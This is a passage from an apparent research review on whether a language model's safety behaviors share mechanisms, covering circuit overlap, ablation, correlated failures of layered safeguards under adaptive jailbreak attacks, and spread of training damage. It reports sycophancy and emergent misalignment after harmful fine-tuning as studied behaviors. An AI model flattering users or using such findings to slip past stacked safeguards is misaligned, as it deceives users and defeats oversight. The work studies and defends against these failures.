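Even that baseline doesn't account for parts that every task needs. Li and Subramani found that the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average when the units were whole components and each prompt's circuit contained 10% of them. This is about ten times the chance level, even though some pairs of tasks were as different as adding numbers and answering science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were feed-forward blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads directed about three-quarters of its attention to the marker at the start of every text, so it probably has no task-specific role.

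A comparison of two safety behaviors therefore also needs circuits for unrelated tasks. If the circuits for refusing and admitting ignorance overlap by 0.60, and each overlaps by 0.56 with a circuit for addition, there is little evidence that the two behaviors share a mechanism specific to them. The evidence would be much stronger if the overlap with addition were 0.20. The same control would help interpret the shared core of refusal features that Joad and colleagues found, since some of those features may be active in many answers unrelated to refusing.

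Once the parts that appear in every circuit are removed, the parts left to compare may not matter much. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani ablated the components that belonged to only one of the two circuits. For addition, this removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, it damaged unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

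### How the unit of analysis changes the answer

The same two behaviors can appear to share nearly all of their mechanism or almost none of it, depending on whether the circuits are made of components or neurons. In the two Gemma-2 models that Li and Subramani studied, the component-level circuits of any two tasks overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for evaluating logical expressions and for completing the sentence about Bilbo and Frodo were identical. The neuron-level circuits of any two tasks overlapped by at most 0.19 in all five models, except those for an easy and a hard version of the same science test, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56.

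The high component-level figures are weak evidence of how these models work. Gemma-2-2B has only 234 components, so a top-10% circuit contains 24, and the method selected feed-forward blocks for nearly all of them. The model has only 26 such blocks, so two circuits that each contained 22 of them, chosen at random, would overlap by about 0.73. Each block also contains more than 9,000 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without sharing any neurons.

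Neuron-level overlaps, by contrast, can look negligible even when they are well above chance. The average neuron-level circuit in Gemma-2-2B contained 2,242 of 239,616 neurons, so two circuits of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005 by chance. An overlap of 0.1 would be about twenty times that.

Features behave more like neurons than like components. Palit and colleagues compared attribution graphs for truthfulness and reasoning, which they considered the most closely related of their four concepts. The average overlap was below 0.07 for every combination of layers. By the last layers, a typical prompt had about 460 features found only in the reasoning graph, 250 found only in the truthfulness graph and fewer than 40 found in both.

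Low overlap between concepts is evidence of separate mechanisms only if it is clearly lower than the overlap within each concept, and Palit and colleagues note that graphs for different prompts within one concept also overlap little. The within-concept overlap serves as a baseline, as the split-half cosine does in a comparison of directions. Some features did recur within each concept. For example, two features in the first layer, one for insults about intelligence and one for expletives and slurs, each appeared in about half of the toxicity graphs. The graphs also explain only the probes' scores, so separate graphs for truthfulness and reasoning do not show that the model uses separate mechanisms to answer truthfully and to reason.

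Circuit overlap also depends on the extraction method. Li and Subramani repeated their work with relevance patching, which calculates the gradients by different rules. For the same task and model, the component-level circuits from relevance patching and EAP-IG had an average overlap of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Comparing a refusal circuit from one paper with a circuit for admitting ignorance from another would therefore be close to meaningless if the papers used different extraction methods.

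### Different circuits that do the same work

Low overlap between two behaviors' circuits would be good evidence of independence if each behavior had only one circuit. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this assumption with a simple copying task. After reading a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, the model should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control set, and extracted three circuits for each of the five conditions in each of five small models. The task was always the same, so any differences among the 75 circuits came from the tokens or the extraction.

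Circuits for different frequency bands had clearly different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences are weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms, because edges found for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues call this apparent difference in mechanism "phantom specialization".

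Their explanation is that a network often has several routes for the same computation. Suppose either of two edges can carry a signal. An algorithm that removes unnecessary edges will keep one of them, and a slight difference in the inputs can determine which. If it keeps one edge for refusal and the other for admitting ignorance, the circuits will look separate at that point, even though either behavior can use either edge. The backup components described in the previous section can mislead an ablation experiment for a similar reason.

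Makou and colleagues' tests might have been too weak to find real differences, so they also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorized answer. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit tests detected the difference. This makes the negative result on copying more convincing. But that result comes from a narrow task in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. It also comes from comparing versions of one behavior, and two safety behaviors are more likely to have real differences.

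A simple precaution is to extract each behavior's circuit several times from different samples of prompts. If two refusal circuits overlap by 0.4, an overlap of 0.35 between a refusal circuit and a circuit for admitting ignorance is high. Makou and colleagues also recommend keeping only the edges that appear in most of the extractions.

### Running one behavior's circuit on the other

Running one behavior's circuit on the other behavior's prompts is more informative than counting the parts the two circuits share. Hanna and colleagues introduced this measure, cross-task faithfulness, in 2024. To test a refusal circuit on admissions of ignorance, the researcher reuses only the list of edges found on the refusal prompts. The researcher runs the model on a question about Michael Batkin, keeps the normal values on those edges, and gives every other edge its value from the matching question about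 Michael Jordan. If the model still admits ignorance, the refusal circuit is sufficient for that behavior too.

Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, including naming the country that a capital belongs to and naming the category that a thing belongs to. The circuits for these two tasks had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Jaccard overlap and cosine similarity cannot show this difference because they are symmetric. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and cross-task faithfulness correlated at 0.86. Hanna and colleagues still warn against predicting one from the other, because the relationship is least reliable for moderate overlaps, where researchers most need it.

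The asymmetry may be largely due to circuit size. The category circuit was much bigger than the others and also worked moderately well on unrelated tasks, such as matching verbs to subjects. The whole model, treated as a circuit, would score 1 on every task. A fair test compares circuits of equal size and includes unrelated tasks, as a comparison of overlaps does.

The result also depends on which edges the researcher keeps. Some studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, instead of only the edges the method selected. Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. With so many extra edges, a refusal circuit might well reproduce admissions of ignorance without revealing anything about what the two behaviors share.

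In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle used circuit overlap and cross-task faithfulness to test whether language models separate grammar from thought, as the human brain seems to. They compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half the tasks concerned the form of language, such as grammar, and half concerned its use, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuits for the two kinds of task overlapped little, but so did circuits for different tasks about form, so overlap gave no sign of a common mechanism for grammar. Cross-task faithfulness gave some sign of one, because circuits for either kind of task worked better on other tasks of the same kind than on tasks of the other kind.

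In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano controlled for the wording of the prompts. Five models calculated expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3, written in digits or in words, and the two versions gave similar circuits. Spelling out the same expression without calculating it gave a different circuit. The circuits for arithmetic and for language were largely separate, even when both tasks involved working out which parts of an expression or sentence belong together. The circuits therefore depended mainly on the ability a task required, not on its vocabulary.

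Comparing refusals with admissions of ignorance requires a similar control, because the two behaviors require different abilities but often produce the same words. A researcher could instruct the model to reply with one letter when it refuses and another when it does not know. Any circuit overlap that remained could not be due to both replies containing the same apology.

Kisako and colleagues also divided each cross-task score by the score of the task's own circuit. If the refusal circuit scores 0.45 on admissions of ignorance and the circuit for admitting ignorance scores 0.90, the normalized value is 0.5. Scores of 0.05 and 0.10 also give 0.5, even though neither circuit then explains the behavior. The raw scores should therefore appear alongside the normalized ones.

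### Comparing damage and swapping values

Cross-task faithfulness shows whether a circuit is sufficient for a second behavior. Ablating the circuit shows whether the second behavior needs it. Li and Subramani compared the loss of accuracy when they ablated a task's own circuit with the average loss when they ablated the circuits of the other five tasks. They call the difference the specificity gap:

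specificity gap for A = loss on A from A's circuit − average loss on A from the other circuits

With whole components as the units, the gap was only 0.7 percentage points, so removing another task's circuit was about as harmful as removing the task's own. With neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros did not remove this contrast, which makes it less likely that abnormal activations caused it. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of features were about as specific as circuits made of neurons but had only a tenth as many units.

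A cross-ablation experiment that removes whole components is therefore likely to find that any two safety behaviors fail together. If ablating a refusal circuit made of feed-forward blocks also stops a model from admitting ignorance, the researcher should test an unrelated ability, such as addition, to see whether the ablation damaged the model more generally.

Two behaviors may also use the same part for different purposes, and swapping values can distinguish this from real sharing. Suppose a feed-forward block appears in the circuits for both refusing and admitting ignorance. The researcher runs the model on the question about Michael Batkin but replaces the block's output with its output from the question about Michael Jordan. If the model now invents a sport, the block matters for admitting ignorance. The researcher then repeats the run using the block's output from a harmful request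 that the model refused. If the model declines again, the block provides a signal that works for both behaviors. If it still invents a sport, the block probably does something different in each.

Makou and colleagues swapped internal values between frequency bands in this way and found them interchangeable. This result is much stronger evidence of a common mechanism than shared edges, because swapping tests what the parts compute. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the value from the harmful request may not fit the rest of the activations, so the output could change even if both behaviors use the same signal. Swapping in values from an unrelated prompt would show how much disruption to expect.

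### Refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B

A swap or a repair can also target a single direction instead of a whole component. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, did this for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. For each direction, they split the network at the layer where that direction worked well. The circuit before that layer produces the coordinate (the activations' projection onto the direction), and the circuit after it carries changes in the coordinate to the output.

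For refusal, they scored the earlier edges by how much each contributed to the coordinate at layer 15, and then ablated the 3,000 highest-ranked edges. To measure the effect, they used the log-odds that the model would begin with a refusal, where positive values favor refusing. On 64 harmful prompts, the average fell from 4.9 to −9.7, while ablating random sets of edges left it at 4.6 or above. They then kept the edges ablated but restored the coordinate to its normal value at every token of the prompt. The log-odds rose to 4.1:

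(4.099 − (−9.734)) / (4.943 − (−9.734)) = 94.2%

One number per token was enough to recover almost all of the refusal signal that the ablation had removed. The test favors this outcome, because Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu selected the edges for their contribution to that same coordinate. They also measured the recovery only at the end of the prompt, not in full answers. They acknowledge that the result does not show that all refusal depends on a single direction.

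The results for sycophancy were different. They first steered the model away from sycophancy at layer 20, which lowered its average sycophancy score from 80 to 39 out of 100. A circuit of 2,998 edges carried nearly all of this effect. When the steering could spread only through those edges, the score was still 39, and when they blocked the edges, it returned to 80. A researcher might easily conclude from this that these edges are the sycophancy circuit.

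They then examined sycophancy that arose without steering. They gave the model each question twice, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction not to be, and measured how much the instruction shifted its preference between a sycophantic answer and a normal one. Steering along the direction had controlled sycophancy effectively, but replacing only the coordinate along it in the sycophantic run with its value from the other run removed just 30% of this shift. Replacing everything else at that layer removed 49%, and replacing the complete state removed 81%.

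For example, suppose the later layers compute a tendency to agree, s = a + 2b, where a is the coordinate along the steering direction and b is some other property of the activations. A sycophantic instruction raises both a and b by 1, so s rises by 3. Steering that lowers a by 3 cancels the whole effect, and it acts entirely through the edges that read a. But restoring a to its value before the instruction removes only 1 of the 3 units, because the other 2 come through b. Steering therefore acts through a real circuit, but a different circuit normally contributes more to the tendency to agree.

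The natural sycophancy circuit also seems to be much larger. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu extracted circuits directly from the sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions. Ablating a circuit of about 10,000 edges almost eliminated sycophancy, but that circuit could not produce much sycophancy by itself. They needed about 100,000 edges for a circuit that could do that too. Comparing the compact steering circuits of two behaviors could therefore miss most of what the behaviors share, or suggest that they share a mechanism they seldom use.

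Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did not test either behavior's circuits on the other behavior, so their results do not show whether refusal and sycophancy share a mechanism. Counting shared edges would not settle the question because the circuits differ so much in size. At layer 15, their smallest connected circuit for producing the refusal coordinate had 699 edges, while the smallest faithful circuit for a sycophancy coordinate had 16,451. Even if the sycophancy circuit contained every refusal edge, the Jaccard overlap would be only 0.04. A more informative test would be to ablate each behavior's circuit and measure whether the other behavior changes, then check whether restoring one behavior's coordinate repairs the other.

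## Whether safeguards fail on the same attacks

Ablating directions and comparing circuits require access to a model's internals. A researcher can also try the same attacks on two safeguards and compare which ones defeat each, which requires only the outputs. This directly measures how often both safeguards fail at once, and Dung and Mai's argument about defense in depth depends on that frequency. It is much weaker evidence about mechanisms, because safeguards that share no parts can still fail together.

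### From correlation to joint failure

Suppose a researcher tests two safeguards on the same inputs and writes down 1 for each failure and 0 for each success. The failure correlation φ is the ordinary correlation between these two columns, which is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the safeguards fail at rates p₁ and p₂, the covariance is P(both fail) − p₁p₂, and each standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

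P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any two safeguards tested on the same inputs. If each fails 10% of the time, the square root is 0.09. Both then fail on 1% of inputs when φ is 0, on 5.5% when φ is 0.5, and on 10% when φ is 1. A second safeguard can therefore be useful even when the correlation is substantial. When φ is 0.5, it stops 45% of the attempts that get past the first.

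A low φ matters more when failures are rare. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand attempts and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million attempts. A φ of 0.1 raises that to about 100 in a million.

φ can reach 1 only if the two safeguards fail equally often. If one fails on 10% of inputs and the other on 40%, they can both fail on at most 10%. For p₁ ≤ p₂, the highest possible value is

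φ_max = √( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) )

which is 0.41 in this example. A researcher who saw a φ of 0.41 might call the correlation moderate, even though every input that defeated the stronger safeguard also defeated the weaker one. There is a lower limit too. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time cannot have a φ below −0.11, because the joint failure rate cannot be negative. It is therefore best to report φ together with both failure rates and the joint failure rate.

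If one safeguard never fails in the test, its results have a standard deviation of zero, so φ is undefined. The researcher then knows that no tested attack defeated both safeguards, but doesn't know whether an attack that defeated the stronger one would also defeat the other.

φ is also not enough to decide which safeguard to add, because failure rates matter too. Suppose the first safeguard fails 5% of the time. If the second also fails 5% of the time and the φ between them is 0.5, both fail together 2.6% of the time. If the second is instead independent of the first (φ = 0) but fails 60% of the time, both fail together 3% of the time, which is slightly worse.

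### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without communicating, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Reliability estimates usually assumed that programs developed independently would also fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million further tests and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked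 reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence because the result was about 100 standard deviations from the expected value.

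The students' universities do not explain the overlap. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 tests, and a California program failed on all of those tests too. The California program failed on 936 tests in total, so if their failures were independent, we would expect less than one joint failure. The φ for this pair is about 0.59, the highest value their failure rates allow.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Some students had made the same subtle mistake. For example, four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This fault made each of the four fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. So a shared mistake does not necessarily produce many joint failures, because its effects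 depend on the rest of the program.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that majority votes among three of the experiment's programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. The experiment is therefore not a good reason to avoid using several versions altogether, though it is sometimes cited as one. However, some sets of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average benefit does not guarantee that any particular combination is good.

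### How difficulty alone produces joint failures

Two safeguards can also fail together without sharing a fault, because some inputs are harder than others. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes an emergency cooling system with two pumps, either of which is enough. If one pump has failed, conditions are probably stressful, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, conditions are so bad 10% of the time that every pump fails, and the rest of the time every pump works. Two pumps are then no better than one, even though neither affects the other.

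Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics for software. Imagine choosing a program at random from all those that programmers might write for a task. Let θ(x) be the probability that it fails on input x, which is a measure of how difficult x is. If we choose two programs independently, the probability that both fail on x is

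θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

For any given input, then, the failures are independent. But the system has to deal with many different inputs, so the overall joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all of them. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence would predict. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally difficult. If some are harder than others, even programs developed with no contact will fail together more often than independence predicts.

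Suppose two safeguards each fail 20% of the time on the harder half of harmful requests and never fail on the other half. Each fails on 10% of requests overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1%. But both fail on 4% of the harder requests (0.2 × 0.2) and on none of the others, so the joint failure rate is 2%, twice the independent rate, even though the safeguards share no mechanism. The extra 1% is the variance of θ, which differs from its average of 0.1 by 0.1 on every request (0.1² = 0.01).

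In the same example, one failure makes another more likely. If the first safeguard fails, the request must have come from the harder half, so the second fails with probability 20% instead of 10%.

If two safeguards find the same requests equally difficult, dividing the variance by p(1 − p) gives the correlation that difficulty alone produces:

φ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

φ is 0.11 in the example, but it can be much higher. If each safeguard fails 55% of the time on the same set of about 18% of requests and never fails on the rest, each still fails on 10% of requests overall, but φ is 0.5. A researcher who found such a correlation between refusing and admitting ignorance could easily mistake it for evidence of a common mechanism.

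The effect also grows as designers add more safeguards. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that failed on average twice in 10,000 inputs, where no input caused more than 10% of the programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because the inputs varied in difficulty, reaching that rate would take seventeen programs. These figures come from an assumed distribution, not real software, but they show how wrong a calculation that assumes independence can be when difficulty varies even slightly.

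### Safeguards that find different inputs difficult

The variance appears in Eckhardt and Lee's result because both programs come from the same population, so whatever is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two programs to come from different development methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes

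P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance between two safeguards' failure rates can be negative. Suppose that on half of all requests, safeguard A fails 20% of the time and B never fails, and that on the other half the rates are swapped. Each safeguard fails on 10% of requests overall, but they never fail together, whereas independent safeguards with the same overall failure rates would both fail on 1% of requests.

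This is the best a developer could hope for, and it may be rare in practice. Littlewood and colleagues note that the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment gave a positive covariance. A different experiment, in which researchers deliberately inserted errors into programs, gave a negative one, but Littlewood and colleagues describe that case as rather contrived.

A more realistic aim is to reduce the covariance. If two methods produce equally reliable safeguards that tend to fail on different inputs, combining them gives a lower expected joint failure rate than using either method twice. A developer could train refusal and admitting ignorance on different kinds of data, so that each covers cases that are hard for the other. But the advantage may disappear if the second method is much less reliable than the first.

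These formulas describe averages over all the programs a method might produce. A developer's particular pair of safeguards may fail together more or less often than average, and the developer can only find out how often by measuring.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured joint failures for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. They chose a weak model because correlations are measurable only if attacks sometimes succeed. The safeguards were:

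- a filter for improbable text
- a check for unusual tokens
- a separate guard model that classifies prompts and answers
- two probes that read Vicuna's activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a procedure that queries the model on several altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority.

They used 100 harmful requests and attacks that adapted to each safeguard. They attacked each safeguard separately, as well as the model with no safeguard, and repeated everything three times with different random choices.

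They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is how often the same *request* gets past both safeguards when the attacker adapts to each one separately. The second is how often the same *input*, word for word, defeats both, which is what the identity for joint failure describes. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against the system with all its safeguards running together. Two safeguards might be vulnerable on the same requests but to differently worded attacks, which would make the first quantity high and the second low.

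**The same request.** The correlations Alotaibi and Ahmed found between safeguards are not strong evidence of common weaknesses, because repeated attacks on the model with no safeguard were correlated about as strongly. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. With no safeguard, the average correlation between repeated attacks was 0.620. Five of the 15 pairs exceeded this average, but by at most 0.026, which is well within the noise because the three estimates behind the average ranged from 0.564 to 0.658.

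The comparison is limited because the 0.620 baseline is also close to a ceiling. The attacks involve chance, so even two copies of the same safeguard would fail on somewhat different requests, and their correlation might also be around 0.6. The correlation could therefore be much the same for identical safeguards as for safeguards that share only the underlying model. Most of the safeguards also made almost no difference. Attacks succeeded on 74% of attempts with no safeguard and on 72% to 75% with each of five safeguards, so comparing two of these five was close to comparing the undefended model with itself.

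The guard model was the exception, since only 3% of attacks got past it. Its correlations with the other safeguards were low, between 0.014 and 0.110, largely because the failure rates differed rather than because the guard failed on different requests. The text filter failed on 72% of attempts, so its φ with the guard could not be much above 0.11. The measured value was 0.110, which means that almost every request that got past the guard also got past the filter.

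Alotaibi and Ahmed then estimated how much of the correlation was due to some requests being easier to get answered than others. They measured a request's difficulty by how often the attacks succeeded with no safeguard present. Controlling for difficulty reduced the average correlation across the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a 71% drop.

They also fitted a model in which each safeguard has its own strength and each request has its own difficulty:

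log-odds that safeguard d fails on request i = α_d + u_i

Here α_d is higher for weaker safeguards and u_i is higher for requests that succeed more easily. Because all the safeguards share u_i, their failures are correlated across requests, but they are independent for any particular request. This is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation in a form researchers can fit to data. The model predicts an average correlation of 0.487, which is 83% of the correlation Alotaibi and Ahmed observed.

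The 71% figure varied by model and attack, falling to 34% on Llama 2, which refuses harmful requests much more readily, and to 48% on Vicuna under a different kind of attack. The measure of difficulty also includes any weakness in Vicuna's safety training, which all seven safeguards rely on to some extent. If that training is part of the reason they fail together, controlling for difficulty removes the evidence for it. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest testing this by strengthening the underlying model while leaving the safeguards unchanged. If the model is a common cause of failure, the correlations that remain after controlling for difficulty should fall.

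Alotaibi and Ahmed next ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 attack prompts. The text filter and the early-layer probe failed on exactly the same prompts (φ = 1.000) because neither blocked any. Both passed on the model's own answers, so each also had a φ of 1.000 with the undefended model. Four of the seven safeguards returned the model's own answer to nearly every prompt. Without results for the undefended model, a researcher could easily mistake inactive safeguards for ones that share a mechanism.

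Blocking many prompts doesn't necessarily help. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway. The probe's failures had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the undefended model.

When the assembled system included the guard model, too few attacks succeeded for the comparison to be informative. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested the other six safeguards together. Attacks on the six together succeeded in 57% of attempts, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. The individual tests had suggested a better result, because only 47% of requests had got past all six when each was tested separately.

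They attribute this gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance may explain much of it. A request counts toward the 47% only if six separate attacks all succeed, while only one attack has to succeed against the assembled system. A similar gap would appear even with no safeguards. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.620, the identity implies that two separate attacks on the undefended model would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. That 7-point drop is about the size of the gaps they found for pairs of safeguards.

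The evidence that safeguards interact is much stronger on harmless requests, which involved no attack. When tested separately, the safeguards refused 60 of 100 harmless requests between them. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own.

The results also depended on the kind of attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used a second kind, with about a thirtieth as many attempts, the share that got past the guard rose from 3% to 19%. The share that got past each of the other six safeguards fell to between 7% and 24%. A developer who had tested only the first kind would have greatly overestimated how well the guard blocks attacks.

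Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the safeguards are not independent, but that they cannot use their design to attribute this dependence to the pairing of mechanisms. They are right that their results don't show a shared mechanism, and the same is true of most correlations between safeguards.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two AI judges screening an agent's actions missed the same dangerous cases far more often than an AI judge and a fixed set of rules did.

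### Testing two behaviors inside one model

A researcher can adapt this design to two behaviors, such as refusing and admitting ignorance, but different prompts trigger them. A model cannot fully show both in a single answer, since a refusal hides whether it would otherwise have admitted ignorance. The researcher can instead use matched test items, each pairing a harmful request with a harmless question that the model cannot answer. The two prompts match in topic, length and form as far as possible. Acceptable versions of both serve as controls, as in the sets of four that Son and colleagues wrote.

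The researcher applies the same families of attack to every prompt in an item and records whether each safeguard fails. Refusal fails if the model provides harmful help, and the admission of ignorance fails if the model makes up an answer. The acceptable prompts show whether an attack has damaged the model more generally.

Grading errors can also create a correlation between failures of the two behaviors. A grader that scores long, confident answers too leniently might miss failures of both behaviors on the same items. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, a person reviewed 341 answers that the automatic grader had judged inconsistently across repeated attempts, and agreed with its majority verdict no more often than chance would predict. Using different graders for the two behaviors, and having people check a sample of the grades for each, would reduce this problem.

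The researcher should also include runs with no attack and repeat every attack several times. The repeats show how consistently each behavior fails on the same items, and that consistency limits how strongly the two behaviors can correlate. If repeated tests of refusal correlate at 0.6 and repeated tests of admitting ignorance correlate at 0.4, the measured correlation between the two behaviors would be only about √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, even if they were perfectly related.

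When controlling for item difficulty, it is better to measure difficulty in other models. In the model under study, an item may look difficult because the two behaviors share a weak mechanism, and the control would then hide evidence of that mechanism. This is only a partial solution, because other models can have similar weaknesses, especially if their developers used similar training data. It helps to report the correlation both with and without the control.

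An attacker who wants harmful help will usually design attacks to defeat refusal rather than the admission of ignorance. The researcher can therefore measure whether those attacks also make the model invent answers, and then test the reverse. Suppose attacks on refusal raise the rate of invented answers from 18% to 50%, while attacks on the admission of ignorance raise harmful compliance only from 5% to 7%. Attacks on refusal would then threaten both behaviors, while attacks on the admission of ignorance would mainly threaten that behavior alone. φ and cosine similarity cannot show this difference because they are symmetric.

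To test whether admitting ignorance works as a backup on harmful requests, the researcher needs a separate set of harmful requests that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. The researcher then measures how often the model admits that it doesn't know when refusal fails. If it does so 30% of the time, but 70% of the time on matched harmless questions under the same attack, the backup works less often on harmful requests, where the developer most needs it.

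### Correlations across prompts, attacks and models

Researchers can calculate a correlation across prompts, across attack families or across models, and each answers a different question.

A correlation across prompts uses one model and one attack family. It shows whether refusal and the admission of ignorance fail on the same prompts. A positive correlation might come from a shared mechanism, or from some topics being difficult for both behaviors.

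To measure the correlation across attack families, the researcher calculates each behavior's failure rate under each family and compares the two lists. This shows whether the kinds of attack that work well against refusal also tend to work well against admitting ignorance. It is the most relevant of the three correlations for a developer worried about a new attack, but it requires many genuinely different families. With only five, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

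A correlation across models shows whether models that refuse reliably also admit ignorance reliably. It is weak evidence about any one model, because a developer that does a lot of safety training will probably improve both behaviors even if they have separate mechanisms. Or some developers might concentrate on refusal and others on factual accuracy, which would produce a negative correlation across models even if the two behaviors fail together within each one.

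Pooling data from different attack families before calculating φ mixes up whether the same families defeat both behaviors with whether both behaviors fail on the same prompts within a family. Suppose each behavior fails on 10% of items under one attack family and 60% under another, and the failures are independent within each family. If the researcher pools equal numbers of items from both families, each behavior fails on 35% of them, so independence would predict a joint failure rate of 12.25%. The actual rate is the average of 1% and 36%, or 18.5%, which gives a φ of 0.27. This correlation arises because the second family is more effective against both behaviors, and it doesn't show that they tend to fail on the same prompts within a family.

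A correlation that survives all these controls still doesn't identify the cause. The researcher can record internal signals during the attacks and look for one that weakens when both behaviors fail, as Zhao and colleagues' measure of harmfulness sometimes did when refusal failed. The researcher can then restore that signal to its normal value during the attack and see which behaviors recover. If both do, the signal is probably part of a common mechanism. If only refusal recovers, the attack must also be disrupting the admission of ignorance in some other way.

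## Whether training damage spreads from one behavior to another

Developers and their customers often fine-tune models, and this can weaken a safety behavior even when nobody intends it to. If fine-tuning also weakens a second behavior that the training data didn't involve, the two behaviors may share a mechanism. This test resembles cross-ablation, except that the researcher chooses only the training examples, and training determines which parts of the network change.

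### The damage-transfer design

The researcher fine-tunes a model on examples that weaken behavior A, leaves behavior B out of the data, and measures both at several points during training, called checkpoints. A second copy of the model gets the reverse treatment. A third gets the same amount of training on neutral data, such as ordinary instructions, because any fine-tuning can change a model somewhat. Here is an invented example:

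| Training data | Steps | Refuses harmful requests | Admits ignorance | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100 | 94% | 80% | 70% |
| Neutral | 400 | 92% | 78% | 70% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 100 | 72% | 78% | 70% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 400 | 22% | 57% | 69% |
| Invented answers | 400 | 88% | 18% | 69% |

The transfer ratio is B's loss divided by A's loss, with both losses measured against the neutral copy at the same checkpoint:

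T(A→B) = [B(neutral) − B(A-trained)] / [A(neutral) − A(A-trained)]

After 400 steps, this gives

T(refusal → ignorance) = (78 − 57) / (92 − 22) = 0.30

T(ignorance → refusal) = (92 − 88) / (78 − 18) = 0.07

After 100 steps, the first ratio is 0.09, so a researcher who stopped there would miss most of the spread. The ratio can also keep rising after A has fallen as far as it can. It is therefore best to compare ratios at checkpoints where A has fallen by the same amount, and to report the losses along with the ratios.

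A comparison copy of the model, trained on harmless data, is essential. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on harmful examples from four domains and, separately, on the same amount of harmless data. The harmful data raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions by 128 units, but the harmless data raised it by 115. The difference was much clearer in the answers the models wrote, with 27% misaligned after the harmful training and 1% after the harmless training.

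Evaluations also need to check the model's general ability and the form of its answers. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) found that models trained on code sometimes answered ordinary questions with code. Such answers could lower the measured misalignment rate without making the model safer.

Keeping B out of the data is difficult because an example of compliance with a harmful request can contain made-up chemistry, which also trains the model to invent answers. The researcher should also repeat the training with several random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, only three of four runs produced enough misaligned answers to analyze.

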